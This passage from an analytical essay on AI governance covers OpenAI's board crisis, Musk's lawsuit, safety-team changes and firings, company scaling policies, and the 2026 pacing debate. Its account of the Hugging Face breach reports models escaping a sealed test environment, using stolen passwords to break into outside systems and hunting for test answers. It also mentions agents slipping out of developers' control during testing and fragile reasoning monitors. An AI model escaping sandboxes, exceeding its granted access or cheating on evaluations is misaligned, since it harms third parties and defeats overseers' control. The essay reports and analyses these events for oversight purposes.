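*q* × *b* + (1 − *q*) × *c* > *a*

or, rearranged,

*q* > (*a* − *c*) ÷ (*b* − *c*)

In an invented example, the directors score not acting at 60, acting and keeping the staff at 80, and a collapse at 10. They should then act only if they think the staff are at least 71% likely to remain. This threshold depends heavily on how bad they think a collapse would be, and falls to about 33% if they score it at 50. Sutskever testified that when executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, Toner replied to the effect that this outcome could be consistent with the company's mission.

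After November 2023, every director knew that the staff might leave. If there is only a 10% chance that they stay, then under the first set of scores the board should dismiss a chief executive only when keeping him scores below 17. The board's legal power had not changed, but a director would need a much more serious reason to use it. The employees might have reacted differently if the board had explained itself, so the crisis doesn't prove that staff will always side with a chief executive.

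OpenAI later also sought to free its for-profit arm from the nonprofit's legal control. It had to finish restructuring by the end of 2025 to secure all of a $40 billion funding round, according to Fortune. Former employees, including Kokotajlo, signed an open letter against the plan, and some of them filed a brief in Musk's case. In May 2025, following talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI said the nonprofit would stay in control.

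The former employees may have influenced that retreat, but the attorneys general had the power to block the plan and had been reviewing it since the previous year. Under the terms they accepted that October, the nonprofit appoints the directors of the new for-profit company, and its safety committee can halt the release of a model. This power is narrower than the power to dismiss the chief executive but easier to use, because employees are less likely to leave over a delayed product. The committee's members still need someone inside the company to tell them that a model is dangerous.

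### A trial that turned on dates

Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of breaking a promise to keep OpenAI a nonprofit and of enriching themselves. He wanted the court to undo the restructuring and remove Altman. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reported that he asked for $150 billion in damages, to go to a charitable trust. OpenAI's lawyers said that nobody had made such a promise and that Musk was trying to help xAI. Altman testified that the founders hadn't wanted AGI to be "under the control of any one person". Brockman and Sutskever had written something similar to Musk in 2017.

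The trial lasted three weeks. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers made clear early on that she did not want a debate over AI's dangers, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026). On 18 May 2026, a nine-person jury deliberated for less than two hours and found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, but the judge adopted its finding and dismissed the claims.

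The two claims had time limits of two and three years (The Ringer, 2026). Musk sued in 2024, so even the longer limit reached back only to 2021, and he had been arguing with the others about a for-profit company since 2017. The jury decided that he had missed the deadline, so it had nothing left to consider.

The court ended the case on procedural grounds, without deciding whether Altman and Brockman had made a binding promise or broken one. Even a ruling for Musk on both points would not have shown that nonprofit control makes AI safer, because charitable trust law doesn't depend on whether it does.

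Musk dismissed the finding as a technicality about the calendar and said he would appeal, according to The Decoder (2026). But time limits serve a purpose, because witnesses forget and other people make plans assuming that an unchallenged arrangement will last. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult, because the date on which Musk ran out of time was a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's answer.

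Sarah Kreps, a technology policy scholar at Cornell University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the trial was a reminder of how much AI's future depends on a few powerful people and "their personal rivalries". A victory for Musk would have been a dramatic example, but after nine years of rivalry, the verdict left OpenAI's structure, leaders and safety rules unchanged. The suit's main effect so far has been to make the records public.

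### Superalignment and the promise of computing power

In July 2023, four months before the board crisis, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI much more intelligent than themselves. Sutskever led it with fellow researcher Jan Leike. OpenAI promised that over four years the team would get 20% of the computing power the company had already secured.

The promise was for 20% of the computing power OpenAI had in 2023, so the team's share of the total would shrink as the company added more. If the team received the full amount every year while OpenAI's supply tripled annually, the total would be 27 times as large by the fourth year, and the team's share would be about 0.7%. OpenAI did not publish how much the team received. When Leike resigned in May 2024, he wrote that the team had sometimes struggled for computing power and that safety had taken a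 back seat to "shiny products".

Sutskever left the same week, and OpenAI dissolved the team. In a reply reproduced in *Sam and Greg's response to OpenAI Safety researcher claims*, Altman agreed with Leike that "we have a lot more to do". He and Brockman added that there was no proven playbook for reaching AGI.

The board crisis probably hurt Superalignment, since one of its two leaders had voted to dismiss Altman and then lost his own board seat. But Leike's complaint was about resources and priorities, and a company selling a popular product would have been short of computing power with or without a feud. Mądry's case is also evidence against a simple story of revenge, because OpenAI moved him out of his safety post in 2024 even though he had resigned in support of Altman. In Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, a former senior employee said that Mądry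 had at one point been the only person in a safety role with any real power.

### The right to warn

Some employees wanted to be able to speak publicly even if they lost the argument inside the company. Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign an agreement never to criticise OpenAI, although he expected to lose shares that made up about 85% of his family's net worth. After journalists exposed such agreements in May, OpenAI told former employees that it would not enforce them.

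On 4 June eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to stop banning criticism about risks, set up an anonymous way to reach directors, regulators and outside experts, support open criticism, and not punish people who go public after other routes have failed. Hinton, Bengio and Russell endorsed the letter.

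Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* objected that the signatories called the company reckless but offered few details. The complaint was fair, although the signatories said confidentiality agreements prevented them from giving details. Outsiders therefore had to judge the warning mainly by who made it.

OpenAI retreated over the agreements before the letter appeared, so the letter can't have caused the retreat. It also can't have caused the company to create its Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI had announced a week before the letter with many of its directors as members, according to VentureBeat. The letter may have had more influence on the whistleblower protections in California's SB 53, though legislators could also have got the idea from the state's expert advisers.

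### The safety teams since 2024

OpenAI has reorganised its safety work repeatedly.

| Team | Its task | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Controlling AI much more intelligent than people | Dissolved in May 2024 after both leaders resigned |
| AGI Readiness | Judging whether OpenAI and the world were ready for AGI | Dissolved in October 2024 when its head, Miles Brundage, left, partly over limits on what he could publish |
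| Safety systems | Making models safe to use | Merged with research under a single leader in July 2026, as its head, Johannes Heidecke, left |
| Preparedness | Assessing whether models posed catastrophic risks | Work split by subject at the end of July 2026, though OpenAI denies disbanding the team |

The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* reported that the merger put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, who became vice-president of research and safety. Weeks later, in August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team. An OpenAI spokesperson denied this on 18 August, saying that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), nobody disputes that arrangement,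 and the Financial Times has not withdrawn its report.

The two sides therefore seem to disagree mostly about whether several specialists who report to one person are still a team. Who can stop a release matters more for safety, and OpenAI had not named the people in charge of each subject.

There are reasonable arguments for both arrangements. Specialists who work beside the engineers learn about problems sooner, and a central team can end up issuing warnings that nobody acts on. But specialists inside a product team may find it harder to oppose a launch, and dividing the work by subject could leave nobody responsible for a danger that spans several. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, combined hacking with AI agents working together over a long period.

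In early August, under the new arrangement, OpenAI slowed work on its next model after finding that the model's hacking ability had reached the level the company calls critical. This shows that OpenAI could still exercise restraint without the old team, though the team's members may have done the work behind the decision before July.

The reorganisation has an obvious commercial motive. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, described the change as streamlining, and had also closed its video app. The end of Superalignment was connected to a personal quarrel, but nothing in the reports connects the reorganisation to one.

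### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the outside group that OpenAI brought in to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. Balesni had also worked on the investigation. Wang had helped lead the writing of safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

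A week later the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni's *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Each gave a different account of what had led to the dismissal:

- Korbak said that OpenAI told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He answered that talking to METR was his job, and that the company was still writing its rules while the investigation was under way.
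- Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning readable. He said that senior people knew about this work, and that he had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.
- Wang had been given access to an executive's email for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do. She said that she then opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes.

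All three denied leaking to The Information, a news site that had reported on 1 September that a new OpenAI model might be harder to monitor. They pointed out that the article had damaged their own work.

OpenAI said on 9 October that a thorough investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers*, 2026). It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Associated Press, in ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not describe the violations (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

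Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work. The clearest conflict is over the rules. OpenAI calls them clear, while Korbak and colleagues write that people were working them out "in real time". Comparing a dated copy of the policy with Korbak's messages to METR would do much to settle his case. It would not help with Wang's, which does not involve METR and depends on whether she opened the email by accident.

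Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that OpenAI had dismissed two researchers in April 2024, including Leopold Aschenbrenner of the Superalignment team. Aschenbrenner later said that the supposed leak was a brainstorming document he had shared with outside researchers, and that OpenAI had told him it would have warned him instead of firing him if he hadn't sent the board a memo about weak security. Safety researchers talk to outsiders more than most employees do, so they would break confidentiality rules more often and be punished more often even if the company treated everyone alike. To show that OpenAI singles them out, one would need to know how it punishes other employees for the same conduct.

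The three researchers and OpenAI's leaders seem to mostly agree about the science. Researchers can monitor many models by reading the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Korbak and colleagues want companies to avoid designs that make this harder. They quote Jakub Pachocki, one of the researchers who resigned in support of Altman in 2023, calling such monitoring "fragile". The dispute is about control over who may discuss the problem with outsiders.

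The letter's main request was that OpenAI keep Altman's 12 September promise to give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. The researchers feared that the company would use their dismissal to justify ending or restricting its work with METR. If METR's access shrinks, that will support their fear, though OpenAI could have other reasons for reducing it. The dismissals might also discourage the remaining staff from telling evaluators what they know, which would weaken the arrangement even if the company kept the exact terms of its promise. That effect would be hard to detect, because people afraid to speak seldom say so publicly.

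*OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) argues that AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. California, which is trying to change that, has sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI's culture put growth ahead of safety and that the company failed to follow its own policies. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but answered the state's subpoenas mostly with material that was already public.

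These are one side's unproven allegations, and the attorney general, like Musk, will choose exhibits to try to win a case. But the state is asking about safety procedures, which Musk's trial mostly did not cover. If the case goes ahead, a judge could order OpenAI to hand over the policies that applied during the METR investigation and the records of who decided to test the models.

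## How company safety frameworks spread

When OpenAI slowed work on a model in August 2026 because of the model's hacking ability, it was responding to a danger level it had defined in its own safety framework. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, six months after the letter calling for a pause. No company agreed to that pause, but most leading developers now have a framework, and California requires the large ones to publish theirs.

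### How a responsible scaling policy works

The idea came largely from ARC Evals, now METR, which called it a responsible scaling policy. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) lists five things a developer should settle in advance: which capabilities would be too dangerous for its current safeguards, which safeguards it would need, how it will test for those capabilities, what it will do if a model's capabilities exceed what the safeguards can handle, and how outsiders can check.

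Anthropic (2023) turned this into a series of safety levels, loosely based on the rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Level 1 was for models that obviously couldn't cause a catastrophe, such as a chess program, and level 2 was for the chatbots of the day. A model reached level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse beyond what search engines and textbooks already allowed, or if it could do half of a list of tasks needed to survive and copy itself without help. Anthropic took a catastrophe to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It left level 4 undefined but promised to define it before training a level 3 model.

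For biological weapons, the policy worked like this:

1. Anthropic tests a model during training after every fourfold increase in effective computing power, which counts better methods as well as more chips. It also tests every three months.
2. The testers look for anything the model could do with extra training costing up to 1% of the original, because a thief could remove the model's refusals that cheaply.
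3. If the model sets off the test, Anthropic may continue training only if criminals and terrorists are unlikely to be able to steal it. Otherwise it must pause.
4. Before releasing the model, Anthropic has leading experts spend dozens of hours trying to get seriously dangerous help from it. They must fail.

The tests were supposed to go off early, with a sixfold safety margin. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at an amount of computing *D*. A model just below *D*/6 passes the test, and by the next test it has grown at most fourfold, to

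4 × *D*/6 ≈ 0.67*D*

which sets off the test while the model is still safe. But if the margin is really only threefold, the model can reach 4 × *D*/3 ≈ 1.33*D* before anyone tests it again. The scheme therefore depends on knowing roughly how far away the danger is. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it hadn't designed its tests in one field to establish the margin, and that its methods couldn't predict it with confidence.

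### An argument among people who feared AI

In October 2023, people who mostly agreed that AI might kill everyone argued on two web forums about whether company safety frameworks were a good idea.

Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the company's policy, defended these frameworks in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023). His premise was that anyone who wants a pause must have some condition for ending it. He argued that campaigners should ask companies and governments to write that condition into their policies, because "pause" on its own doesn't specify what anyone should do.

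Paul Christiano had done much of the thinking behind the idea, and the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover* billed him as "the world's leading AI safety researcher". He claimed less for it than Hubinger did. Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, wrote that a long, enforced, worldwide pause that also covered chip-making would reduce the risk further, but seemed unlikely without much clearer evidence of danger. He thought a very good policy might cut the risk tenfold, and conceded that a company causing a 1% risk of extinction could hardly call itself responsible. His main premise was that voluntary policies would make good laws easier to pass, and he said he would have serious reservations about them otherwise.

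Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, defended the policies as a compromise. "If it were all up to me, the world would pause now," Karnofsky (2023) wrote in *We're not ready*. But he feared that campaigners would get a partial pause, such as a ban on large training runs, and that AI would leap ahead when the ban ended because chips and methods had kept improving. He thought a conditional pause could attract people who considered the danger remote.

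All three men had helped develop or promote these policies. Karnofsky also disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

Siméon Campos, who had been studying safety standards in nuclear power and other dangerous industries, thought the policies were a poor imitation of what those industries already did. Campos (2023), in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, had three main objections:

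- Nuclear regulators set a tolerable probability of an accident, such as damage to a reactor's core once in 10,000 years, and a design has to meet it. Anthropic called some dangers "unlikely" without saying whether that meant one in ten or one in a thousand.
- The policies had no systematic search for dangers that nobody had thought of, although the worst nuclear accidents surprised the engineers.
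- METR suggested that a company might go past its own limits if less careful rivals were racing ahead. Campos called this the "white knight clause" and said it made the commitments worthless, because every company believes it is one of the good ones.

IAPS's *Responsible Scaling*, which compares Anthropic's policy with British government guidance, supports the first objection by also recommending risk thresholds that outsiders can verify.

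Other critics worried that officials would take the policies as a reason not to pause. One, commenting on Hubinger's post, quoted Dario Amodei, who had explained Anthropic's policy on a podcast that month and said that pausing "doesn't make much sense to me either." Another replied to Hubinger that a good condition for ending a pause would be that scientists understand how to build very capable AI safely, but that nobody could yet turn this into a test.

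One defender of the policies complained that Campos had spent most of his essay proving them insufficient, which their supporters already admitted. The real disagreement was over whether a weak policy now would make a strong law later more or less likely.

The argument had at least one traceable effect. On 26 October METR rewrote a paragraph to stress that it did not intend the policies as a substitute for regulation, and explained in a footnote that worried readers had prompted the change. But the critics changed only how METR described the idea, and Anthropic's thresholds stayed the same.

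### From one company to a legal duty

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Anthropic (2026) says its own policy encouraged both companies to do this. The order of events fits that claim, but governments were also pressing companies. Britain had asked the leading developers to publish their safety policies before the Bletchley summit of November 2023, and Google DeepMind published its framework four days before the next summit opened in Seoul.

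In Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Elon Musk's xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. Each promised to publish a framework by the following summit, in February 2025, though not all of them met the deadline. Each also promised to say what level of risk it would consider intolerable, which it could decide for itself, and not to develop or release a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level.

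| Step | Date | Stage of adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic publishes its policy | September 2023 | Promised |
| OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish frameworks | December 2023 and May 2024 | Promised |
| 16 companies sign the Seoul commitments | May 2024 | Promised |
| Anthropic puts its level 3 safeguards into use | May 2025 | Carried out |
| California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it | Signed September 2025 | Made binding |
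| OpenAI slows work on a model with critical hacking ability | August 2026 | Carried out, at least in part |

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes company frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. If so, Christiano was right that voluntary policies would help to produce laws. But Campos had predicted that officials would settle for a weak version, and SB 53 lists the subjects a framework must cover but lets each developer set its own thresholds and safeguards. Karnofsky had expected companies' policies to set a minimum for the law if there was strong political support for going further. SB 53 doesn't require anyone to pause, so on that point it required less than Anthropic had promised in its policy at the time.

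This doesn't show that the frameworks prevented stronger measures. Less than five months after Anthropic published its policy, Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which went well beyond any company's promises. The legislature passed the bill, but the governor vetoed it. He didn't suggest in his veto message that voluntary policies were enough.

### What Anthropic changed, and why

Anthropic revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* eight times between October 2024 and July 2026. The changelog in the 2026 version gives reasons for most of the changes.

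| Subject | Before | After | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest gap between tests | Three months | Six months (October 2024) | Teams were testing too often to test well |
| Safety margin | Sixfold | No fixed figure (October 2024) | The science couldn't support one |
| AI that can survive and copy itself | Triggers level 3 | Triggers more study (October 2024) | The abilities first chosen didn't need level 3 safeguards |
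| AI that speeds up AI research | Not a level 3 trigger | New threshold (October 2024) | Progress could outpace testing |
| Defining the next level in advance | Required | Dropped (March 2025) | Capabilities don't fall into neat levels |
| Theft by sophisticated insiders | Excluded only the most sophisticated, if working for a state | Excluded all of them (May 2025) | Misuse by ordinary users was the likelier danger |
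| Pausing when safeguards aren't ready | Required | Required only in certain situations (February 2026) | A lone pause could leave the least careful developers in front |
| Public review by outside experts | Not required | Required for some risk reports (February 2026) | More accountability |
| Staff who see the full risk reports | All with regular clearance | At least 200 (July 2026) | Some details were too sensitive |

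Of the nine duties in this list, Anthropic added two and loosened or dropped seven. Some of the loosening was probably sensible. One test done properly over six months is better than two rushed ones, and the company had missed its three-month deadline by only three days.

The changes of spring 2025 are harder to judge because of their timing. Anthropic put its level 3 safeguards into use in May, the same month it narrowed the security standard. Less than two months earlier, it had dropped its commitment to define level 4 before moving to level 3, a commitment Christiano had singled out as one of the most valuable parts of the policy. The reasons Anthropic gave may be sound, but a company that wanted to avoid an inconvenient promise would have changed it at the same time.

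Experience with level 3 also undermined the premise that tests would show when a model became dangerous. Anthropic adopted the safeguards because it could no longer make a good case that the risk from biological weapons was low. Karnofsky (2026) explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that nine months later, after a large randomised trial, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic by then and led the rewrite of its policy, now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single threshold that would come early enough to prevent harm and late enough to persuade governments.

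This supports Campos's complaint about vague thresholds, but stating an acceptable probability wouldn't have solved the problem, because nobody could have measured whether the model exceeded it. Campos would reply that a company that can't show a model is safe shouldn't build it. Anthropic added the safeguards as a precaution but didn't stop development.

Campos's more alarming estimate remains untested. Some forecasters and safety researchers had told him that level 3 systems might have a more than 1%, and perhaps 5%, chance of causing extinction each year. Such systems have now been in use for about a year and a half. Even at 5% a year, the chance of surviving that period is 0.95^1.5, or about 93%, so humanity's survival is very weak evidence about who was right.

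The policy changed what Anthropic's staff worked on. Karnofsky credits it with making the company much better at blocking requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. This required programs that screen questions and answers, as well as the cooperation of many departments. He isn't sure the result was worth the effort, but his account supports the defenders' claim that a company will work harder to meet a standard it would be embarrassed to miss.

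### The promise to pause

The biggest change was to the promise to pause. In 2023, Anthropic had committed to pausing whenever its models became too capable for its safeguards, and to managing its finances so that it could afford to. It could not cite other companies' dangerous models as a reason to continue, except in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI in a way that threatened catastrophe. According to a comment on Hubinger's post, the policy's second version let the company lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold first.

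The July 2026 version of Anthropic's safety framework requires the company to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or strong evidence that every competitor at that level has good safeguards and its own are worse. The framework does not require a delay in a close race with a careless rival, the case that worried people most in 2023, but Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing.

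Anthropic argues that the danger depends on all the developers together, so if one pauses, the least careful will set the pace. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The company also doubted that it could meet the later levels alone. According to Anthropic, a study by the research organisation RAND had described the security needed against the most capable states as "currently not possible".

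Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word. Karnofsky answers that a voluntary pause was "not a core goal" of these policies. That fits METR's original text, which included the escape clause, but is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's documents. As late as 2025, the introduction to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* described it as a "first-of-its-kind public commitment" not to train or release catastrophically dangerous models without safeguards. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression it gave.

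Hubinger's claim that the policies were "pauses done right" has therefore held up worst, at least for voluntary ones. Campos was right that competition would weaken the commitments, though Anthropic rewrote its policy instead of invoking an emergency. The new version resembles two suggestions he made in 2023: that companies separately publish what they think the whole industry should do, and that they promise stricter measures on condition that their rivals do the same. There is no sign that Anthropic got either idea from him, and anyone thinking about the problem of one company holding back alone might arrive at them.

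In April 2025 OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It also removed persuasion from the dangers its framework tracked, whereas Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework that September.

### Why rivalry did not stop the spread

A conditional promise is cheap for anyone who doesn't expect the condition to be met. If *p* is the chance that a model reaches the threshold before the safeguards are ready, and *C* is the cost of stopping, the expected cost of the promise is

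*p* × *C*

Suppose stopping would cost $2 billion. An executive who sees a 1% chance of having to stop expects the promise to cost $20 million, while an immediate pause would cost $2 billion. One who sees a 50% chance expects the promise to cost $1 billion, but presumably thinks avoiding the danger is worth that much. The disagreement about danger that made the pause letter so divisive therefore made this promise easier to accept. METR designed the promise to attract both people who wanted a moratorium and people who thought it was too early to worry.

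Writing a framework also takes few resources, and METR's *Published company policies* offers example drafts and advice. Companies could choose their own thresholds and change them later, which further reduced the expected burden.

If this explanation is right, companies will want to change the promise as *p* rises. Anthropic changed its promise. Its leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would cross the next thresholds within two years, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the strongest safeguards ready by then without pausing, possibly for years, or doing something just as drastic. He says the rewrite was mainly meant to correct design flaws, but from the company's point of view, a promise that could have forced it to pause for years was a flaw.

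Fear of stricter law may also have helped frameworks spread. When METR published its proposal, a California state senator and Britain's technology secretary were already discussing responsible scaling, and a company with its own policy could hope to influence the official one. Companies later loosened their commitments to pause but kept publishing frameworks, as the law came to require, which fits this explanation. But publishing is also much easier than pausing, and that ease alone could explain the pattern. Internal emails from before the Seoul summit might show which reason mattered more.

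Rivalry may even have helped the frameworks spread faster, because a company without one looks careless beside a competitor that has published its own. Anthropic hoped for this effect and called it a "race to the top". The same competition later gave Anthropic a reason to weaken its promise to pause.

Meta's case is the clearest evidence against the idea that disputes among famous scientists decide outcomes. It signed the Seoul commitments and published a framework while its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, was publicly calling the danger imaginary. Meta didn't have to settle whether he or Hinton was right, because it could choose its own thresholds and expect never to reach them. A legislature voting on a pause can't avoid the question so easily, because it has to impose the burden on people who think the danger is unreal. Disputes may therefore matter more for measures that bind everyone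 at once, but a pause is also far more burdensome than a framework, and a single comparison can't show which of these differences matters.

Public argument doesn't explain the later revisions well either. Campos and the other critics in October 2023 wanted stricter policies, but Anthropic's became looser. Karnofsky got the changes he wanted, but he had pressed for them for about a year as an employee whose main job was the policy.

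## The 2026 dispute over slowing AI development

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause AI development on its own. On 4 June it became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code, and warned that AI might soon build its own successors without meaningful human oversight, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. As each generation of AI does more of the work of designing the next, progress could speed up until people can no longer follow it.

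### The breach

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes how it happened. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models, its newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger research prototype, in an environment meant to be sealed. The models found a previously unknown flaw that let them reach the open internet. They then used stolen passwords and further flaws to get into Hugging Face's working systems, where they looked for the answers to the test.

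Hugging Face noticed the intrusion, contained it and reported it to the police days before OpenAI realised its own models were responsible. OpenAI later shut down the prototype and restricted access to it. Altman said the attack was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that it had forced OpenAI to pause its model training.

### The employees' letter

On 28 July, a week after the disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

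Signatures on the letter's site grew from 1,171 in an early version to 1,224 within about a day. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), by the blogger Mowshowitz, reproduces a count that Andrew Trask made on the first evening by searching the list for company names and comparing the totals with staff numbers on LinkedIn.

| Company | Signatories | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
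| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

These shares are rough, because the staff numbers include people who aren't involved in building models. The organisers also seem to have focused on senior people. The chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all signed, as did Amodei.

The organisers didn't explain on the site how they checked that signatories worked where they claimed to. They were in touch with at least one signatory, an OpenAI employee known online as roon, who signed under a real name and found that the organisers had listed the pseudonym instead. They also interpreted "employees of frontier AI companies" loosely enough to include someone from OpenAI's charitable foundation. Still, a false name would be easier to spot on this list than on the 2023 pause letter, because colleagues could recognise it.

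The wording let people with very different views sign. Mowshowitz points out that the letter calls only for preparation, uses the term "pacing" rather than "pause", and doesn't specify how bad the danger might be. Micah Carroll of OpenAI signed and thinks the world may urgently need an internationally coordinated slowdown, or even an indefinite ban. Another OpenAI signatory, who posts as viemccoy, is "not in favor of stopping". Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, doesn't know whether a slowdown will ever be necessary but thinks it would be negligent not to plan for one.

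Nate Soares objected to this vagueness. He thought the phrase "address emerging risks" would make the public think of models that break out of tests, while many signatories had the end of humanity in mind. He compared the letter's cheerful opening to engineers praising the better commutes a bridge could bring while they disagreed about whether it would collapse. Mowshowitz agreed that the letter understated the danger, but thought a blunter text would have lost too many signatures.

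Signing took less courage than signing the 2024 *Right to Warn* letter had, because OpenAI helped with the wording this time and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the result. Anthropic employees who signed were agreeing with their chief executive, which may help explain the high share of signers there. The signatures are better evidence of how insiders see the pace of research, which they observe directly, than of what they would give up to slow it.

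### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September, Amodei went further than the letter in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) and called for companies to start slowing down. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous AI. He compared studying them to doing psychology experiments on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers would have something to study with the extra time. He thinks even a year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

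He had changed his mind for two reasons. AI had been speeding up AI research since roughly the summer, and in the attack on Hugging Face he saw a "fanatically devoted collective" of agents attacking targets nobody had given them. The agents did little damage, but he worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar, more skilled swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He gives no calculation for this forecast.

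His plan has three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this at once and called on governments to require it of other companies.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, above all China, and work out how to check that everyone complies.

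The second step needs help from governments because competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing on how much to produce. The third step also has a competitive side. When Amodei (2026) restated the plan in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he called for both talks with China and "holding the line" on export controls, which keep the best chips from Chinese companies.

### Evaluators inside the company

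Outside testers usually see a finished model and the documents the developer gives them. Amodei admitted the weakness of this arrangement, as Ball (2026) notes in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*. Anthropic publishes hundreds of pages about its models, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". An evaluator who works inside the company can look for what it left out.

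Anthropic put this into practice in October. It gave six METR employees company equipment, a place to work and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also named SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and said the company was in early discussions with Hugging Face. Anthropic wants evaluators to neither own shares in the company they examine nor depend on it financially.

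The terms of publication matter as much as the access. METR had reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report under an older agreement that let Anthropic veto the whole review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic cut nothing and that the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But the reviewers had seen only the company's own report.

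Under the new arrangement, METR could examine far more evidence but publish less. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk, but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose the cuts and say whether its findings depended on the removed evidence, and it published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss.

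Anthropic said it made the cuts because the information could help other developers move faster. That concern is sensible for a company that wants to slow the race, but a company protecting trade secrets could give the same reason, and readers can't tell which motive was behind the cuts. They have to accept METR's conclusions largely on METR's credibility, so the arrangement requires them to trust METR instead of Anthropic.

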